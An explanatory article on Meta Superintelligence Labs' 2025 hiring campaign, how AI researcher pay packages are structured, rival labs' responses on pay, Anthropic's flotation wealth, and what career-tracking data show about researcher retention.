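# Meta Superintelligence Labs and the market for AI researchers: pay, competition and safety culture

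## What Meta offered in 2025, and how AI researchers are paid

Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) is the artificial intelligence division of Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced it on 30 June 2025 and put Alexandr Wang in charge. "Superintelligence" means AI that outperforms people at essentially every intellectual task. MSL builds Meta's large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. It competes with the other frontier labs, companies that train some of the most capable AI models. Its main competitors are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google DeepMind and Anthropic (which makes Claude).

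In its first months, the division drew more attention for its hiring than for its models. Zuckerberg personally recruited researchers from rival labs and start-ups, and the press reported that some of his offers were worth hundreds of millions of dollars each. Rivals raised their own pay in response. The offers also mattered to people who worry about the dangers of AI, because some of the labs that lost staff describe safe development as their purpose, and such labs depend partly on employees who won't leave just for higher pay. It is hard to judge whether money weakens a lab's safety culture without knowing what Meta offered, and the public evidence on that is thinner than the headlines suggest.

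### Llama 4 and the Scale AI deal

Meta had run an AI research laboratory, FAIR, since 2013, and from 2023 it released a family of language models called Llama. The fourth version came out in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) called its reception tepid. Zuckerberg was unhappy with it and had staff work overtime. Meta then delayed a larger model, Behemoth, because its leadership doubted what the model could do.

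In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for a non-voting 49% stake in Scale AI, a company that labels data for training AI models and tests the trained models. Wang, Scale's founder and chief executive, moved to Meta as chief AI officer. The deal valued Scale at about $29 billion. The $14.3 billion bought a stake in a business, so it does not measure what Meta pays Wang. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Zuckerberg had been willing to invest $5 billion and that Wang had countered with $20 billion.

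Zuckerberg also tried to buy start-ups. Ilya Sutskever refused to sell Safe Superintelligence, and talks with Thinking Machines Lab and the search company Perplexity did not lead to a purchase. He had more success recruiting individuals. Fortune described a "literal list" of people he wanted, and according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, he visited people at home, sometimes bringing homemade soup. One researcher thought his message was a hoax and did not answer it for days. Others doubted Meta's AI work or did not know what their position would be in the reorganisation.

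In his memo of 30 June, Zuckerberg named eleven recruits and placed Meta's existing AI teams inside MSL, along with a new group, TBD Lab, which would build the next language models. The American Bazaar reported that by the end of the summer he had hired more than 50 specialists from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Apple, Anthropic, xAI and other firms.

### How a package is built

A package is the total value of an offer over its term. For a senior AI researcher, salary is usually a small part of it. The employer may add a signing bonus, which is cash for joining, and yearly bonuses that depend on performance. Most of the value tends to be in an equity grant, which is pay in the form of shares or rights to shares. These vest, meaning they become the employee's own, gradually on a schedule that commonly runs for four years, and anyone who leaves early gives up whatever has not yet vested.

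Researchers lose their unvested shares when they resign, which makes it expensive to hire them from a rival. If a researcher holds $60 million in unvested shares, the new employer has to replace that amount before its offer amounts to a raise. Press reports of an offer's total value rarely separate this replacement from new money.

A hypothetical $300 million package over four years might include a salary of $1 million a year, a $16 million signing bonus and $280 million in shares, with 40% of the shares vesting in the first year and 20% in each of the other three. The researcher would receive $129 million in the first year and $57 million in each later year. Someone describing this contract could truthfully give the signing bonus as $16 million, the first-year pay as $129 million or the total as $300 million. If the shares vested evenly instead, the total would stay the same but first-year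 pay would fall to $87 million. If the share price halved before any shares vested, the researcher would receive $160 million in total.

Meta's shares trade on a stock exchange, so employees can sell them soon after they vest. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies in 2025, and their staff generally had to wait for a sale that the company arranged. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* identifies this as the real break with custom, because Meta's offers included liquid pay that sometimes far exceeded the stock options that vest over many years elsewhere. A candidate would have good reason to value $50 million in Meta shares more than $50 million in a start-up's options, unless they expected the start-up to grow very fast.

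### The dispute over $100 million

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the $100 million figure famous when he said on a podcast in June 2025 that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of that size and had failed to win over his best people. The second claim no longer held by the end of the month. Sternlicht (2025), in *Meta poaches OpenAI researchers for ‘superintelligence’ effort*, cites a Bloomberg report of 28 June that four OpenAI researchers were joining Wang's team.

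Meta's executives took questions about the bonuses at a company-wide meeting on 26 June, and someone leaked the discussion to The Verge. Bort and Temkin (2025), in *Meta is offering multi-million pay for AI researchers*, drew on that leak and on a researcher whom Meta had just hired. They concluded the packages were worth many millions of dollars, but that nobody was really getting a $100 million signing bonus. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said that sums of that size were for a few leadership roles.

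WIRED's *Here's What Mark Zuckerberg Is Offering Top AI Talent* then reported a larger figure, with top packages worth up to $300 million over four years and some shares vesting immediately in the first year. It reported at least ten such offers to OpenAI staff. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) repeated the total and added that pay could top $100 million in the first year. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called such statements false and said, in a remark quoted in *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, that the packages had been "misrepresented all over the place".

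Separating the three kinds of number resolves much of this conflict. An offer of $300 million with heavy early vesting pays more than $100 million in its first year and need not include a large signing bonus. Altman could have been roughly right about the size of the offers but wrong about their form, and Bosworth could have been right to deny the bonuses. Stone's denial is harder to reconcile with this explanation because he also rejected WIRED's account and gave no figure of his own.

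It is also unclear who received the offers. Fortune wrote of top-tier researchers, *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* of executives, and Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, of both. Bosworth's answer depended on this distinction. Information Age added that supposedly none of the people on $300 million had come from OpenAI, although Meta had by then hired at least ten of OpenAI's researchers. WIRED's figure of ten referred to offers, so the two reports can both be true if the OpenAI staff who received the largest offers refused them and others joined for less. Some of the candidates did tell WIRED that they expected to have more impact at OpenAI.

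Everyone who gave a number had a reason to prefer it. A high figure suited Altman because it made Meta look desperate and the people who stayed at OpenAI look loyal, though his own staff could also learn from it what they might be worth elsewhere. Bosworth was speaking to thousands of employees who had received no such offer, and a low figure would calm them and lower the next candidate's expectations. The researchers are the most likely anonymous sources for such stories. A high published number helps a candidate who is still negotiating, while one who has already joined may prefer colleagues to think the sum was modest.

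Reports of private offers can show that Meta made some very large ones, and roughly how large, but they are poor evidence of the terms. A reporter who hears "$300 million" from a candidate may never see the vesting schedule or the conditions on the bonuses. Coverage by several outlets adds little evidence, because Fortune, Axios, Information Age and the DeepLearning.AI article all repeated WIRED's figure or one very like it. Reporters also have no reason to write about an unremarkable offer, so the published cases come from the extreme top of the range.

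The New York Times reported that Zuckerberg's offers to people at OpenAI and Google ranged from $1 million to $100 million, so the largest were 100 times the smallest. The lower offers are the closest thing to a comparison with ordinary pay. MSL had about 3,000 employees in 2025, and the 50 or so summer recruits made up less than 2% of them. If an established Meta researcher earned $1 million a year (an illustrative figure, not a reported salary), a package of $300 million over four years would cost as much each year as 75 such researchers.

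### Matt Deitke and Andrew Tulloch

Matt Deitke was 24 when Meta approached him. He had left a doctoral programme at the University of Washington and worked at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle on Molmo, a chatbot that handles images and sound as well as text. In November 2024 he co-founded Vercept, a start-up with about ten employees that was building AI agents. Meta reportedly offered him $125 million in mid-2025, and he refused. Zuckerberg then met him in person and raised the offer to a reported $250 million over four years, which Deitke accepted.

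That averages $62.5 million a year, for a researcher whose whole company had reportedly raised $16.5 million. How much of it was cash and how quickly the shares would vest are not public. The doubling is perhaps more informative than the total, because Deitke's ability cannot have changed between the two offers. The first was therefore an opening bid, and Meta had been willing to pay much more.

Meta's reported offer to Andrew Tulloch was larger, but the evidence for it is weaker. Tulloch spent 11 years at Meta before leaving in 2023 for OpenAI, where he helped train GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3. He then helped Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, found the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Zuckerberg approached more than a dozen of the start-up's employees after Murati refused to sell it to Meta. The Journal put the offer to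 Tulloch at up to $1.5 billion over six years.

The "up to" total assumed top bonuses and a strong performance by Meta's shares, so it was the contract's best-case value, not its value when offered. Stone called the report "inaccurate and ridiculous", a denial that Gizmodo repeated a year later, but he did not say what the offer had been. Tulloch turned the offer down but joined Meta in October 2025, about two months after the story broke. A spokesperson for Thinking Machines Lab said he was leaving for personal reasons.

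Nobody has disclosed what he accepted. Calcalist's *Meta loses its $1.5 billion AI recruit* states that Meta hired him with a package reportedly worth as much as $1.5 billion, but that figure comes from an earlier offer, which the same article notes he turned down.

Tulloch stayed at Meta for less than a year. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, first reported his departure on 9 September 2026, and said he had delayed it until Meta launched Muse, its personal AI agent, the day before. The Wall Street Journal reported on 10 September that he was going to Anthropic. When TNW's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving* appeared, neither company had confirmed the move and his own website still listed him at Meta. A day later, InternetUA's *Зірковий дослідник ШІ залишає Meta та переходить до Anthropic* (2026) reported that his job at Anthropic would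 be to work on model performance and inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. The only evidence for his move to Anthropic is these press reports.

He gave no public reason for leaving, so his departure is not evidence that money failed to keep him. It is also unclear how much he gave up, since that depends on how his shares vested. If they vested evenly over six years, he would have earned about 15% of them in 11 months. If none vested before the first anniversary, he would have left with no shares, and if vesting was heavily weighted toward the start, he could have kept a large part of the total.

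### Why a buyer would pay so much

The argument for packages of this size starts with the price of computing. Frontier labs train their models on many thousands of specialised chips, and Meta planned to invest up to $72 billion in 2025, including in data centres, according to The American Bazaar. If a company spends C dollars a year on computing and a researcher finds a way to get the same results with a fraction x less of it, the company saves xC dollars a year. If the researcher costs P dollars a year, the saving exceeds that cost when x is greater than P/C.

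For a package of $300 million over four years, P is $75 million. Against the full $72 billion, the researcher would have to improve efficiency by about 0.1% to justify the pay. That threshold is too low, because much of the equipment serves advertising and existing products, and it lasts for several years. If only a tenth of the $72 billion went on training new models, the threshold would rise to about 1%. Improvements of that size are plausible for someone who knows which methods worked at another lab and, just as usefully, which expensive experiments failed there. The same calculation applies to avoiding mistakes, since a poor decision early in a long training run can waste most of what the run cost. Meta had just had a disappointing release with Llama 4.

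The value of hiring one researcher is the gain over whoever Meta would otherwise have employed. If a colleague on ordinary pay would have found the same improvement three months later, the star recruit is worth only three months of savings. An employer also can't easily tell, in advance or even afterwards, which member of a team is responsible for a better model.

The calculation also gives only the most that a company could rationally pay. Actual pay depends on how many other companies are bidding and on what the researcher would lose by moving. If Meta were the only bidder, a researcher worth $500 million to it might move for a few million. When several companies with similar computing bills want the same few people, offers rise towards the maximum, and an offer can double after one meeting, as Deitke's did.

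A company that hires an AI researcher is paying mostly for knowledge, which the researcher can take to a competitor. Tulloch reportedly works at Anthropic on making training and inference cheaper, the kind of work to which the computing argument applies most directly. If the reports of his move are right, Anthropic now benefits from whatever he learned about this work at Meta. Vesting can make leaving expensive for a researcher, but a rival with an equally large computing bill can afford to replace the forfeited shares.

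## What company accounts and pay records show about pay at rival labs

Journalists often credit Meta with setting a new level of pay across the AI industry. Testing that claim requires pay figures from each employer before and after June 2025, and the available figures vary in quality. American employers must report base salaries to the Department of Labor when they sponsor foreign workers for H-1B visas. Companies face legal penalties for misstating costs in a prospectus, the document of accounts and risks they must publish before selling shares to the public. An anonymous source describing an offer faces no such penalties, and most of what outsiders know about pay at OpenAI comes from leaks.

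### Pay before Meta's offers

Pay for AI researchers was already high, and clearly rising, long before MSL existed. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, The New York Times estimated the lab's staffing costs at around $345,000 per employee. Top pay in the field had reached $500,000 by 2017, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, and packages for top-level software engineers passed $700,000 around 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. These figures cover different groups, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

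In May 2025, about three weeks before the Scale AI deal, Reuters cited anonymous sources who said that top OpenAI researchers regularly received more than $10 million a year and that Google DeepMind had offered researchers $20 million a year. The sources also said OpenAI had offered retention bonuses of $2 million, plus $20 million or more in extra equity, to researchers who were thinking of joining Safe Superintelligence. These leaks have the same weaknesses as the leaks about Meta, but they show that labs were bidding eight-figure sums for a few people before Meta's offers became public.

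### OpenAI's counter-offers

In August 2025, just before launching GPT-5, OpenAI announced special awards for about 1,000 employees, roughly a third of its staff. The recipients were researchers and software engineers in applied engineering, scaling and safety. NDTV's *OpenAI Announces Quarterly Bonuses To 1,000 Employees Amid GPT-5 Rollout* put the awards in the mid-single-digit millions of dollars for top researchers and the hundreds of thousands for engineers, paid quarterly over two years. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI offers one-time payouts to retain key AI talent*, quoted Altman as citing "movement in the market" when he explained the awards to staff. Altman also said the company had been considering the change for several weeks, or since about July, when Meta was hiring OpenAI's researchers.

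This is the best evidence that Meta's bids raised pay at another lab, because the employer linked the awards to competition and made them within weeks of Meta's offers. The size of the largest awards is less certain. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, citing The Wall Street Journal, puts OpenAI's retention bonuses at no more than $1.5 million.

OpenAI also dropped its six-month wait before new employees' equity begins to vest, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Sets Record With $1.5 Million Average Stock Grants Per Employee*. The change costs OpenAI little if the new employee stays. It matters most to candidates comparing OpenAI with Meta, which reportedly let some shares vest immediately.

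The best-known figure for OpenAI is an average of $1.5 million in share-based pay per employee in 2025. *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026) puts the workforce at about 4,000 and total share-based pay at 46.2% of revenue. These figures imply about $6 billion in share-based pay and about $13 billion in revenue. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* gives much lower shares of revenue for Google (14.6%) and Facebook (5.9%) before they went public.

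All of this coverage relies on one Wall Street Journal article, so the reports by Quartz, TechSpot and others add no independent support. OpenAI declined to comment. Low (2026), who reposted the Journal's article with its notes, shows that the percentage rests on a projection OpenAI gave investors in the summer of 2025. That projection may have left out the August awards, and it must have included many grants that OpenAI had made or planned before Meta began hiring. The $1.5 million is therefore evidence of how well OpenAI paid in 2025, but not of how much of that pay was a response to Meta.

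The 46.2% figure also makes share-based pay look like a larger part of OpenAI's finances than it was. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, according to audited accounts described in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. If the projection was accurate, share-based pay made up about 18% of that spending.

### Google DeepMind, Apple and Meta

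Google DeepMind had begun trying to retain its researchers before June. According to the May 2025 Reuters report, it had given AI researchers share awards outside the normal yearly cycle and shortened the vesting of some grants from four years to three. Google may have raised pay again after Meta's offers, but its parent company, Alphabet, does not publish DeepMind's share-based pay separately.

Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some DeepMind staff in Britain had non-compete clauses, which bar an employee from joining a competitor for a set time after leaving. The clauses reportedly lasted six months for some staff and a year for some senior researchers, who stayed on the payroll during that time. Google said it used such clauses selectively. California's courts do not enforce them, which helps explain why labs in San Francisco compete mainly through pay. Under a one-year clause,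 Google pays the researcher's salary for that year, but the researcher's knowledge is a year old by the time a rival can use it.

*Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that Apple declined to counter Meta's offer to Ruoming Pang, who oversaw Apple's AI models, and let him leave. The package, reportedly worth hundreds of millions of dollars, exceeded the pay of every top Apple leader except the chief executive.

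Meta's accounts do not show what it paid its recruits, because they report share-based pay for the whole company combined, which came to about $16.7 billion in 2024. If all 50 or so summer recruits had received $75 million a year, the yearly equivalent of the largest packages that WIRED reported, the total would have been $3.75 billion. That is large enough to notice in the accounts, but most of the recruits surely received much less. In July 2025, Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, told investors that employee pay would be the second-largest cause of rising expenses in 2026, after infrastructure, and gave the hiring of technical staff as a reason.

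### Start-ups and licence deals

Start-ups were also paying high salaries before Meta's campaign. Business Insider found visa filings from early 2025 in which Thinking Machines Lab, which had no product yet, offered technical staff base salaries of $450,000 to $500,000. Mr Branding (2025), an anonymous blog and a weak source, gives a range of $150,000 to $500,000 at Safe Superintelligence. These figures exclude equity. Tim Tully, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, told Fortune in 2025 that research scientists at a start-up in its fourth major funding round could receive stock grants of $2 million to $4 million.

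Large companies have also paid to hire start-up founders through deals structured as investments or licences. In March 2024 Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection AI about $650 million, mostly to license its models, and hired its founder Mustafa Suleyman and most of its staff. That August Google made a similar deal with Character.AI for a reported $2.7 billion, which brought back Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. In July 2025 Google paid a reported $2.4 billion to license technology from the coding start-up Windsurf and hired its chief executive.

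Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale AI followed the same pattern at a much higher price. Much of the money in such deals goes to investors and to employees who do not move, so it is not pay in the ordinary sense. But the earlier deals show that more than a year before MSL, buyers were already willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars to obtain a small team.

### Anthropic's refusal to match

In contrast to Altman, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the Big Technology Podcast in July 2025 that he had told staff the company would not respond individually to Meta's offers. Anthropic bases each new hire's offer on their assigned level and does not let candidates negotiate it. Amodei argued that it would be unfair to pay one person ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague because Zuckerberg happened to pick that person.

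The policy also suited Anthropic's finances. If it had matched an offer of $75 million a year for one researcher and then given the same to 50 others at that level to keep pay fair, the cost would have been about $3.8 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.38 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The company could have paid mostly in shares, but a rule of equal treatment still makes matching a rival's bid extremely expensive, whereas an employer that negotiates with each person can match one offer without changing anyone else's pay.

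Fixed offers still allow large differences between levels. *Anthropic, PBC H1B Salaries* (Ellis, 2026) lists 223 positions from 2025 with the title "Member of Technical Staff", with base salaries from $155,605 to $600,000 and a median of $315,000. One research engineer position reached $690,000. *What top US tech firms pay their employees* (Nguyen, 2025) put OpenAI's highest base salary for technical staff at $530,000. These figures suggest that Anthropic's cash pay was not low when Amodei refused to match Meta.

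By mid-2026 the highest base salaries had risen further. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic is quietly minting millionaires, with base salaries hitting $1.38M* (2026) relayed figures from two Anthropic visa filings, which listed base salaries of $1.12 million and $1.38 million. The job title covers both researchers and executives, so it is unclear from the filings whether Anthropic had doubled its top research salary or hired a senior manager from abroad.

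### The $107,000 average

Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, used the prospectus Anthropic updated in November 2026 to calculate an average cost of $106,920 per employee per month, or about $1.28 million a year. The calculation divides $1.7 billion by three months and by the 5,300 employees Anthropic had at the end of September. The true cost per person was somewhat higher, because Anthropic was growing quickly and had fewer employees on average during the quarter.

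The average covers all staff, including recruiters and accountants, and much of it is not cash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026) gives share-based pay for the quarter as $1.07 billion. If the $1.7 billion includes all of that, share-based pay would make up about $67,000 of the monthly average, or roughly $800,000 per employee a year, well below the $1.5 million projected for OpenAI in 2025. The remaining $40,000 or so a month, about $475,000 a year, would cover salaries, bonuses and other staff costs.

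Accounting rules make that comparison less meaningful. Under American rules, a company values most share awards on the day it grants them and spreads that cost over the vesting period. The expense stays the same even if the shares later rise twentyfold. The awards that made Anthropic's early employees rich therefore add little to the $107,000.

Anthropic also had $32.3 billion of restricted stock units that it had not yet counted as an expense. These units are promises to deliver shares once certain conditions are met. The amount comes to about $6 million per employee, and most of it should appear in later accounts as the units vest. In the same quarter, Anthropic recorded a $2.0 billion charge for a programme that matches donations, which cannot be part of the staff bill because it was larger than the whole bill.

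### What staff held at the flotation

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 at $83 each. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports staff holdings from the company's filing. Employees held about 1.8 billion stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, here $2.91 on average, and more than 1.1 billion other share awards. At $83 a share, these holdings were worth about $235 billion after subtracting what employees must pay to use the options. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…* (Fore, 2026) gives a similar total of $232 billion, or $44 million per employee.

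*There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026) has a much higher figure in its headline, $430 billion gained "overnight". The founders' stakes may explain most of the difference. Cameron valued each of the seven stakes at more than $20 billion, and adding them to the staff awards at the first day's closing price of $97.17 gives about $420 billion. "Overnight" is misleading because investors had already valued Anthropic at $965 billion by June, so most of this wealth existed on paper before the flotation.

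The $44 million average also overstates what a typical employee held. Cameron cites estimates from Hill.com that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and about 600 held more than $100 million. With a workforce of 5,300, these estimates put the median near $10 million. Employees other than the founders could sell only up to 10% of their stock on the first day and another 35% after the company reported its 2026 earnings.

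A hypothetical grant shows how a lab that refused to match Meta could produce such sums. Suppose a researcher joined Anthropic in March 2025, when investors valued the company at $61.5 billion, and received share units worth $4 million that vested evenly over four years. The flotation price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, about 24 times as much. The grant did not rise 24 times, because Anthropic issued new shares to investors and employees in the meantime, and each existing share became a smaller part of the company. This is dilution. If V₀ and V₁ are the valuations at the grant and at the flotation, and d is the fraction lost to dilution, the grant is worth

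$4 million × (V₁ / V₀) × (1 − d).

Assuming 30% dilution, the grant would be worth about $68 million. The researcher would have vested about $28 million of that by November 2026, 20 months after joining. With the same growth, a starting grant of $14.6 million would have reached $250 million, the reported value of Deitke's package at Meta. Judging by the filing, the example seems plausible, since $83 is more than 28 times the average option price of $2.91.

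Nobody could have counted on this in the summer of 2025, and the same shares would have been worth far less if Anthropic had done badly. Staff had some reason for optimism, because investors were already negotiating a much higher valuation, which was settled at $183 billion in September. Anthropic employees who turned Meta down gave up a more certain sum for risky shares that turned out to be worth an enormous amount.

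The rise in value also produced the kind of inequality that Amodei had objected to. A colleague with the same skills and the same $4 million grant who joined at the $965 billion valuation would have held about $6 million at the flotation, a tenth or less of what the earlier recruit held. Amodei could reasonably defend how Anthropic sets pay by arguing that the earlier recruit took more risk and that neither gained by bargaining, but the outcomes would still be unequal.

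### What raised pay, and for whom

Meta's bids, rising valuations and a shortage of experienced researchers all pushed pay up. The shortage explains the long rise before 2025 and the eight-figure offers that Reuters reported in May 2025, but not why OpenAI gave awards to a third of its staff in one week that August. Meta's campaign most likely triggered those awards, although other companies were bidding too.

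Anthropic's employees became rich mainly because investors raised the value of shares the company had already granted, which required no response to Meta. Higher valuations also push up offers, because they make unvested shares more expensive to replace. Replacing them came to about $40 million for the researcher in the example. Part of Meta's apparent extravagance in 2025 was probably the cost of replacing shares that had already risen in value.

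"Reset" is therefore too strong a word for Meta's effect on pay. Meta raised the highest bids well above the $10 million to $20 million a year that Reuters had reported, and it hurried OpenAI into paying more. The available records do not show a comparable jump at Google DeepMind, and Apple refused to follow in the one case on record.

The documented pay gains among ordinary engineers went to those already working at a frontier lab. OpenAI's August awards reached engineers as well as star researchers, and Anthropic's rising share price benefited recruiters and accountants too. The evidence for engineers elsewhere is thinner. Nguyen reported in July 2025 that software engineers at lesser-known start-ups valued above $1 billion usually earned a base salary of around $250,000. By March 2026 some start-ups were paying tech-savvy graduates more than $300,000 (Fore, 2026, *As AI threatens to replace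 tech jobs, startups are desperate*). The later figure describes only the best-paying firms, so comparing the two does not show whether typical pay rose.

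## What career-tracking data show about who keeps researchers

Frontier labs rarely publish how many researchers they hire and lose, so outsiders depend on figures from firms such as SignalFire, Zeki Data and People in AI, which assemble career histories from public profiles, mostly on LinkedIn. SignalFire and Zeki both put Anthropic ahead of its rivals at keeping researchers, but by very different margins, in large part because they counted different things.

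### How the firms count people

To build a career-tracking dataset, a firm collects the profiles of people who name a lab as their employer, sorts them by job title and reads the start and end dates. When someone adds a new employer, the firm counts a departure from one company and an arrival at another. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks more than 650 million people, warns that these dates are self-reported and sometimes wrong or missing.

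Profiles also go out of date. A researcher who resigns and takes six months off may appear employed throughout, as may a DeepMind researcher waiting out a non-compete clause. Some researchers have no profile at all. A profile rarely shows whether someone resigned or lost their job, or whether a rival had made them an offer. Each departure also counts the same, whether the person is a Nobel laureate or a recent graduate.

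The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago describes a study that followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades using the US Census Bureau's data on employers and their employees. Those data do not depend on what people write about themselves, but the study's count of researchers in industry stops at 2019, long before Meta's campaign.

### Retention before Meta's offers

On 20 May 2025 SignalFire published two-year retention rates for several labs. It found that 80% of Anthropic's hires who had joined at least two years earlier were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If people leave at a steady rate, the labs lose about 11%, 12%, 18% and 20% of these hires a year, respectively. Fortune described the group as employees hired over the last two years, which would be a much easier test, since someone who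 had joined a month earlier would count as retained.

Anthropic's lead over DeepMind is too small to mean much. SignalFire does not give the size of its groups, but Anthropic's was probably small, since the company was founded in 2021 and these hires joined in its early years. In a group of 200, chance alone could move the retention rate by five or six points either way. Anthropic's 13-point lead over OpenAI is less likely to be due to chance. Meta's figure is a poor measure of retention among its AI researchers, because LinkedIn has no separate entry for Meta's AI teams and SignalFire had to use the whole company.

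SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. For DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1. Tom's Hardware's *Despite $2M salaries, Meta can't keep AI staff* gives the figures as 8.2 and 10.6 and treats them as ratios of head counts. If that reading is right, they partly reflect the sizes of the labs. If OpenAI had three times as many engineers as Anthropic, and engineers at both were equally willing to switch, three would move to Anthropic for every one who moved to OpenAI. SignalFire expected some imbalance because Anthropic was a fashionable start-up and DeepMind had a large, long-serving staff.

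SignalFire's figures do not show that Anthropic's staff resisted Meta's offers, because they cover 2023 and 2024 and were published almost six weeks before Zuckerberg announced MSL. Tom's Hardware nevertheless presented them alongside Meta's packages of over $2 million a year, as though both described the same competition for staff.

The Verge's *Meta is trying to win the AI race with money* has more direct evidence, reporting that Anthropic and DeepMind lost far fewer people to Meta than OpenAI did. But Meta may have made more offers to OpenAI's staff. A fair comparison would need the number of people at each lab who refused offers, which no public dataset records. The article also quotes an OpenAI blog post saying that some offers to researchers expired within hours.

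### Hiring ratios and fast growth

SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (August 2025) instead measured how many engineers a company hires for each one who leaves. The ratio covered about a year, of which only the last few weeks came after MSL's launch. OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War* gives the exact values. According to Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025), retention at Anthropic and OpenAI was difficult to assess because their staffs were so small and their histories so short.

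*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures that Zeki, a British data company, compiled in August 2026. Zeki tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies. It included research scientists, machine-learning engineers and members of technical staff, and excluded managers, executives, interns and customer-facing staff. The total may be an undercount because Zeki used only public information.

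People in AI searched LinkedIn profiles for research scientists and found that 778 had joined Meta over twelve months and 785 had left, a net loss of seven. The count comes second-hand from 宁明亮Seerning (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

| Source | Period | Jobs counted | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OODA Loop (SignalFire data) | Year to August 2025 | Engineers | 2.68 | 2.18 | 2.07 | 1.17 |
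| Nolan (Zeki data) | 2025 | Research and advanced engineering | 22 | 5.7 | 3 | About 2 (DeepMind, third quarter of 2026) |
| 宁明亮Seerning (People in AI data) | Year to August 2026 | Research scientists | – | – | 0.99 | – |

Fast growth flatters this ratio. Suppose two labs each start the year with 1,000 researchers and each lose 100 of them. One grows by 150%, to 2,500, so it must hire 1,600 people, and its ratio is 16 to 1. The other grows by 10%, to 1,100, so it hires 200, and its ratio is 2 to 1. The first lab looks eight times better although both lost 10% of their staff. If g is a lab's growth over the year and a is the fraction of its starting staff that leaves, the ratio is

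R = (g + a) / a = 1 + g/a.

The formula can also be rearranged to estimate the share of staff who leave each year, a = g / (R − 1). Zeki estimates that research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI since 2022. Combined with the 2025 ratios, these rates imply that about 7% of Anthropic's staff and 21% of OpenAI's left in a year. The estimates are rough because they mix growth averaged over several years with ratios from one year, but they are not far from the 11% and 18% implied by SignalFire's retention rates. After correcting for growth, Anthropic still loses a clearly smaller share of its staff than OpenAI.

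SignalFire's own ratio for Anthropic, 2.68, is harder to reconcile with other data. If about 11% of staff left each year, that ratio would mean Anthropic's engineering staff grew by only 18%. If the staff grew by 152%, it would mean departures equalled 90% of the starting staff. Neither result fits what else is known about the company, so SignalFire probably classified engineers or counted moves differently.

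The People in AI figures have a similar problem. They show Anthropic's pool of researchers growing by about 150% in a year, with nearly three-quarters of the pool having joined in that time. If nobody had left, newcomers would make up 60% of the pool, so a share near three-quarters would mean that roughly a third of the earlier researchers had left or changed their job title. Yet People in AI estimates that Meta lost about 19% of its research scientists, and ranks that as the highest rate among four frontier labs. 宁明亮Seerning advises using the data only for rough comparisons between companies, because they come from self-reported profiles and keyword searches.

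Meta's net loss of seven is weak evidence of an exodus. The 19% loss rate implies a pool of about 4,100 scientists, more than MSL's entire staff in 2025, so the count must include people elsewhere in Meta. The rate is also close to the 20% a year that SignalFire's figures imply for all of Meta before MSL existed. Zeki's 3 to 1 ratio covers a wider set of jobs and mostly an earlier period, so both counts could be right if Meta's hiring slowed in 2026 or was mainly for engineering jobs.

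### Why Anthropic kept more people

Anthropic credits its mission for its retention. In SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025), Nick Lewis, who runs Anthropic's recruiting for sales and related roles, says the company interviews every candidate about its values and turns away even very strong ones who do not share them. SignalFire adds that 88% of candidates for technical jobs accept Anthropic's offers. Lewis's account is partly advertising, since he recruits for the company. But the interviews could raise retention by screening out candidates who would have left quickly, even if the mission did nothing to keep people once they had joined.

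The timing gives the mission explanation some support. SignalFire measured Anthropic's 80% retention rate before most of the rise in the company's share price, so the gains of 2026 cannot explain it. OpenAI's valuation also climbed steeply in 2023 and 2024, and it kept a smaller share of its hires. But DeepMind, which belongs to an advertising company, kept almost as large a share as Anthropic, perhaps partly because of its non-compete clauses. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI may also be partly due to OpenAI's troubles, including resignations over safety.

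Money is a much stronger candidate for explaining why researchers stayed in 2025 and 2026. A high share price gives employees a reason to stay only if they hold unvested shares. The hypothetical researcher with the $4 million grant from March 2025 would have forfeited about $40 million by resigning when the company went public. Few rivals would replace that sum for an ordinary member of staff. Someone in this position might also believe in the mission, but would behave the same way without that belief.

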